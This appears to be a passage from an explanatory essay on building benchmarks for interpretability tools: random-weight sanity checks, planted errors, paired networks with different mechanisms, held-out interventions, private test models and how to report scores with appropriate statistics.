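Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran such controls on saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier's decision. They randomised the network's layers one by one, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

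For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by strength stayed similar. But when they also compared whether each pixel counted for or against the network's answer, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. A benchmark designer should therefore decide in advance how much two of a tool's answers must differ to count as different.

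Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same control to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then explained each feature and used the explanation to judge which highlighted words had activated it. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially for larger ones. The scores fell to about chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared.

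The reason may be that a random transformer still preserves information about which word is at each position. Many of its features respond to a single word, such as "trainers", and are easy to explain. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and a measure of this range distinguished trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues conclude that the explanation score is insufficient, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Their result also shows a weakness of the control, because a random network still computes something and a tool may describe it correctly.

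Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction. The researchers froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from a random start.

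| Score | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Explanations of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The closest matches came mostly from the autoencoders whose directions could move, which were only partly random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could combine 0.8 of the random direction with 0.6 of a learned one at right angles to it (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). With the directions frozen, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Detecting a concept is the weakest of these tests, since frozen directions matched the fully trained autoencoder at 0.70 in one setting. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will fit a concept by chance.

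On artificial data built from 3,200 known features, three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the more realistic setting but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the random-weight control into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The test runs the tool on B random networks and compares the results with T, its score on the trained one:

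p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks reach T, p is 4/101, or about 4%. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under 5%. The paper applies the test to probes that use the internal values of BERT, an early Google language model, to detect whether a film review is positive. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish any of them from probes on 100 random networks. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is present in the codes for individual words.

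The paper calls the test a low bar, and it may be even lower on an algorithmic benchmark, because a tool could run the random network, find that it doesn't sort, and report that there is no mechanism. Whenever a network does work, the same tool could guess the mechanism from the task description.

### Planted errors

To catch a tool that solves the task instead of reading the network, the designer needs a network that works almost perfectly but makes a chosen mistake. Suppose a network adds two ten-digit binary numbers, starting from the lowest digit, but drops the carry into the ninth digit when the first eight pairs of digits are all 1 and 1. This happens for one input in 65,536 (4⁸). An ordinary adder written from the task description will mispredict the network's output on exactly these inputs.

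That adder would still agree with the network on 99.998% of inputs, so a designer would learn nothing from average agreement alone and needs to score the planted cases separately.

The control fails if a solver can find the error without reading the network. Trying 1,000 random additions gives about a 1.5% chance of triggering the error, but running all 1,048,576 possible additions will trigger it 16 times, so the designer has to limit the number of runs or use longer inputs. The error may also come from a separate component, in which case a tool could find that component and guess the rest of the mechanism. In a compiled network, the error is part of the program, but training a network to make the error could change the rest of the mechanism, so the designer would have to check the ground truth again.

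A tool could also reproduce all of the network's errors by returning a copy of the network. Sun and Toneva remark that any circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. A benchmark that scores predictions therefore needs to limit the size of the explanation.

### Twenty pairs of networks

Pairs of networks with the same outputs but different mechanisms avoid this problem, because the tool only has to identify which network uses which mechanism. One such pair would have a network for each of the two ways of computing XOR. A full test could use 20 pairs.

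1. For each pair, choose a task with two known mechanisms. Train one network to contain each, using the same architecture and the same training recipe.
2. Check that the two networks give the same output on every input the tool may try. Then check that interchange interventions on each network have the effects that its own mechanism predicts and the other does not.
3. Match the networks on anything else that could give them away, such as the typical size of their weights.
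4. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which network to call A and which to call B.
5. Give the tool both networks and a description of both mechanisms, and ask which network has which.

Because of the coin tosses, a solver blind to the weights gets each pair right with probability 1/2, whatever strategy it uses. On average it gets 10 of the 20. Its chance of getting 15 or more is the number of ways to get 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 right, divided by the number of possible results:

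(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 2%

The designer also needs to know how often a good tool would pass.

| Pairs needed to pass | Blind solver passes | Tool that is right 75% of the time passes | Tool that is right 90% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 5.8% | 79% | 99.8% |
| 15 of 20 | 2.1% | 62% | 99% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 41% | 96% |

A score below 15 is weak evidence against a tool, because a tool that is right three times out of four would still fail 38% of the time. With 40 pairs and a pass mark of 27, the same tool would pass about 90% of the time, and a blind solver would still pass only about 2% of the time.

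The pass mark should rise with the number of entries. If ten blind solvers take the 20-pair test, there is a 19% chance that at least one gets 15 or more pairs right. Raising the mark to 17 cuts that chance to about 1%.

The 2% figure applies only to a solver that can't see the weights. Suppose all 20 pairs use the same two mechanisms, and networks with one of them always have larger weights, which step 3 failed to detect. A tool could sort the networks by weight size and guess once which group has which mechanism. It would get all 20 right half the time and none right the other half, without revealing anything about either mechanism. Using many different mechanisms makes this much less likely. So does building some of the networks another way, such as with a compiler, and checking that the tool does equally well on them.

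Naming the candidates also makes the task easier than ordinary interpretability. A tool can look for a swap for which the two mechanisms give different outputs and try it on both networks. This is a valid way to read a mechanism, but it doesn't show that the tool could have found either one without being given the candidates. Much of the effort goes into steps 1 and 2, because training a chosen circuit into a network often fails.

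### Interventions held back for testing

A tool may fit its explanation to the interventions it has tried. To check for this, the benchmark designer can hold back some interventions until the tool has given its explanation, then test whether the explanation predicts their results. This takes little computing, but every tool's explanation must make predictions, and someone has to make vague explanations precise.

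Random networks can pass this control too. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, alignment maps scored perfectly on untrained language models when tested on interventions held out of training. But those interventions used the same kinds of input as the training set, and a map did worse on new names. A designer should therefore hold out whole kinds of intervention, such as swaps on longer inputs or swaps of two values at once.

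Holding back more interventions for the test leaves the tool fewer to work from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that removing questions can only enlarge the set of explanations that answer the remaining ones perfectly. A tool given too few interventions may therefore return a reasonable explanation that fails the held-back test through bad luck. XOR has only 16 ordered pairs of inputs to divide between the tool and the test, and Méloux and colleagues found that even all 16 may leave more than one explanation.

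### Private test models

Publishing some networks for practice and keeping others secret prevents a tool from using memorised answers and makes it harder for developers to tune a tool to the test. MIB already keeps part of its test data private. Secret networks offer stronger protection than private data because their mechanisms can also be new. They also take the most work of any control, since somebody has to build them, run other people's tools on them and replace them when they leak.

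Keeping the test networks private does not help if they are too much like the public ones. A developer who knows that every network comes from the same compiler could generate thousands more and train a tool to recognise the patterns it produces. Scores can also leak information, because developers who can enter as often as they like and see their score each time can keep whatever changes raise it. The designer can limit entries and include some private networks built by a different method.

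Outsiders also can't check a private answer key. Haklay and colleagues could question published labels for attention heads only because both the models and the labels were public. A private benchmark needs an independent person to check its answer key, and its maintainers should publish the networks after retiring them.

### Reporting the results

A tool's score on each task should appear next to the score of the best solver that couldn't see the weights. If the tool scores 80% and this baseline is 70%, the tool has closed a third of the gap to a perfect score. If the baseline is 100%, the task can't show whether a tool used the network, so the designer should exclude it from any total meant to measure that. The task may still be useful for finding tools that fail.

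The designer should also report scores by task family, so that success on ten versions of a delay task doesn't hide failure on everything else. The families should be defined before any tools are run, because someone who defines them afterwards can choose the grouping that favours a particular tool.

Uncertainty in a tool's success rate has at least two sources: the choice of tasks and the random seed used to train each network. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks with five networks each, and a tool succeeds on every network for six tasks and on none for the other four, for a success rate of 60%. Treating the 50 networks as independent results gives a standard error of 7 percentage points. But the tool's result was the same for all five networks in each task, so there are only ten independent results, and the standard error is about 15 points. A designer can account for this by resampling whole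 tasks instead of single networks. It also helps to report the spread between seeds, because a tool that succeeds on three of five networks for every task has a different weakness from one that fails on whole tasks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers state which alternative explanations a result has ruled out and, if several fit equally well, report all of them instead of picking one. A benchmark's answer key should likewise include every explanation that fits equally well.

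The designer should report failures of the ground truth as openly as failures of the tools, including how many networks failed the checks, what happened to them, and how large any effects outside the reference circuits were. When several good tools give the same answer and it disagrees with the reference, the designer should examine the network before marking the tools down. If the reference turns out to be doubtful, it is fairest to report every tool's score both with and without that task.
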